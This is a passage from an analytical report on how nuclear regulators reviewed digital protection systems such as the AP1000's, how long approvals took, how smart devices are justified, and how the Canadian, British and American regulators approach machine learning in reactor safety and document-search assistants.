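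The British review also led Westinghouse to reassess some of the logic in the AP1000's protection system. The system has four divisions, and most functions start when two of the four agree. Eight functions used fewer divisions, so a fault in one division while another was out for maintenance could have had a greater effect. Westinghouse moved some of the eight to a lower safety category and recommended changes to three, including moving two from one-out-of-two voting to two-out-of-four.

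One difference in Britain came from units of measurement rather than safety rules. Some of the AP1000's algorithms work only in imperial units, so the software for a metric plant has to convert sensor readings before a calculation and convert the results back afterwards. ONR asked for a full justification of this software because an error could affect safety functions across the whole system.

These were plans for a later design stage, not equipment in a working plant. ONR closed the issue but left eight findings for a future plant owner to resolve, including choosing a new operating system for the screens.

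### How long the reviews took

The table gives the dates for five reviews. The periods include time that vendors spent answering questions or producing more evidence.

| Review | Submitted | Accepted | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricon, first NRC review | October 2000 | December 2001 | 14 months |
| RadICS, first NRC review | September 2016 | July 2019 | 34 months |
| HFC-6000, FPGA version, NRC | April 2019 | March 2021 | 23 months |
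| RadICS, three added modules, NRC | April 2020 | June 2020 | 2 months |
| Common Q in the AP1000, ONR | 2014 (Westinghouse's return) | March 2017 | About 3 years |

RadICS's first American review took about eight times as long as the FDA's median review of a medical AI device. Getting approved in a new country is therefore slow, but the two-month review of the added modules suggests that much of the work is needed only once. That favours suppliers with several American customers and may explain why some platforms have public reviews in only one or two countries.

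Future American reviews may take less time. The NRC has proposed a 553-page revision of its reactor licensing rules (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

### Ordinary devices with software inside

Many parts of a modern plant contain small computers, even though the parts were not bought as control systems. MDEP, the programme through which regulators compared their EPR reviews, gives circuit breakers, diesel generators and cooling systems as examples. Regulators call these embedded digital components smart devices. When the EPR projects began, there were few or no regulations for smart devices and little guidance.

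A company that makes circuit breakers sells most of them to factories, offices and ordinary power stations, so it has little reason to redevelop its software to IEC 60880 for a few nuclear customers. In the terms of the worked example, compliance costs more than the strict market is worth. The device still reaches nuclear customers because they, or specialist companies working for them, pay to show that it is good enough. The maker sells the same ordinary industrial version everywhere, rather than one built to the strictest standard.

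Customers in each country may then have to repeat the justification, which requires design records that the maker may not want to share. ONR's inspector had to read ABB's confidential records at ABB's own site, on the fourth such visit during the AP1000 review. Westinghouse was a large nuclear customer of ABB, and a utility that buys a few breakers will have much less influence over their maker.

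Programmable chips inside a platform cause the same difficulty. The AC160 contains 22 types, including some that handle communication between its parts. Westinghouse acknowledged that no nuclear standard for developing such chips existed when engineers designed them, and that little evidence of a safety-focused process survives. ONR requires any future British owner to justify every type in the plant's safety systems.

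Regulators have tried to reduce repeated work by agreeing on what to ask. MDEP's working group on digital control systems issued common positions on keeping designs simple (2013), on choosing and using these limited-purpose devices (July 2014), and on systems that start by mistake (2017). The group closed in April 2018, and a committee of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency took over its work. Common positions can let a customer reuse more of another country's analysis, but they do not oblige a regulator to accept that country's conclusion.

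### Machine learning in nuclear plants

No vendor has licensed machine learning in a reactor protection system. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (September 2024), the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), Britain (ONR) and the United States (NRC) wrote that there was little experience of using AI for nuclear safety or security. The document sets out principles and is not formal guidance in any of the three countries.

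The regulators sort uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the system acts without human involvement. A tool that helps an engineer plan maintenance on a safety system could cause serious harm, but the engineer has time to check its advice. An AI algorithm that controls or protects the reactor may act too quickly for anyone to check. The regulators write that such a system must either work properly or have a more robust system to limit the damage when it fails.

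The main difficulty is that, according to CNSC, ONR and NRC, no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. Safety cases for conventional systems rely on failure probabilities, such as the 10⁻³ that Westinghouse claimed for the AP1000's protection system.

Westinghouse planned to support that claim partly with statistical testing, which might seem to suit AI because it doesn't examine how software works inside. It planned 5,000 simulated demands on one division, enough to support the claim with 99% confidence by the same calculation as for the EPR. It first planned only 230 tests on each of the other divisions, which would have given about 21% confidence. After ONR questioned the number, Westinghouse agreed to 700, which gives about 50%.

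A vendor could run the same tests on a neural network that no longer learns, but the result would be valid only if the simulated demands resembled those the plant will face. The network might respond badly to a situation the tests left out. With conventional software, engineers can also inspect the logic for such cases. The three regulators think most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance. Retraining would produce a new version to test. Westinghouse estimated that its full set of 7,100 tests would take a little over four weeks, and ONR expected any future owner to plan for retesting after software changes.

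The regulators suggest putting simple conventional equipment around the AI to limit what it can do. They regard IEC 60880 and IEEE 7-4.3.2 as possible starting points, though neither was written with AI in mind. They intend to align their approaches as far as practical, but one regulator's acceptance of an AI system will not bind the others. A vendor should therefore expect to justify the system again in each country, as platform makers already do.

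### What the NRC has said since 2024

The NRC has been checking whether its existing guidance works for AI. In February 2025 Matt Dennis, a principal author of the three-country document, said there were few agreed standards for AI in nuclear plants and that existing engineering principles were the best place to start, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). Slides the NRC presented that September describe a review by the Southwest Research Institute, which found possible gaps in 71 regulatory guides and found that existing AI standards did not readily fill them. The institute recommended new guidance on data quality, testing for rare events and systems that fail safely.

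The same review judged the guides on safety-related software adequate for AI, although they might need additions, Nuclear Engineering International reports. The guides can be adequate for assessing a neural network even if the network could not meet them. By autumn 2026 the NRC was still describing its assessment as a foundation for possible changes to guidance and inspections, and its September workshop was due to include a progress update.

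### Where plants use it

American plants have meanwhile adopted AI quickly for work with documents. In November 2024 the Californian start-up Atomic Canyon announced that it had installed a search tool at the Diablo Canyon plant, according to The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025). In August 2026 the company and several industry groups released a shared assistant, NIVA, to the groups' member plants, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). Plants had tested it for six months, including some run by Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. By October the suppliers had offered AI tools to nearly all 94 American reactors, and most had accepted, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear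 Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026).

These tools help staff find and understand records, and a person decides what to do with the result. Most such uses fall into the regulators' least demanding group, but the classification depends on how staff use the answers. An engineer who relies on the assistant to find every maintenance requirement for a safety system could miss one if the tool does. In a similar example from the three regulators, an AI recommends less maintenance on a turbine, which then trips more often, and each trip may force the reactor's safety systems to act.

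We can learn little from document assistants about how vendors respond to different safety rules, because suppliers can sell them without a platform approval. The nuclear evidence on AI is therefore indirect. It shows that a second regulator can require years of additional documentation for a product that hardly changes, and that vendors replace a component when a regulator's standard rules it out. It cannot show whether a regulator would demand training data from reactors in its own country, or whether a vendor would then keep a separate model for each country.

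The dispute over operating systems is probably the closest parallel to machine learning. A trained model has no design records linking each safety requirement to specific logic, so its vendor would have to rely heavily on testing and experience in use. QNX was accepted under the American route largely on experience, while Westinghouse concluded that IEC 60880 ruled it out in Britain. If regulators treat machine learning the same way, a vendor may find it easier to license a model in the United States first and may need a more restricted version for Britain. That prediction rests on one component, however, and the three regulators' joint principles suggest they are about equally cautious so far.
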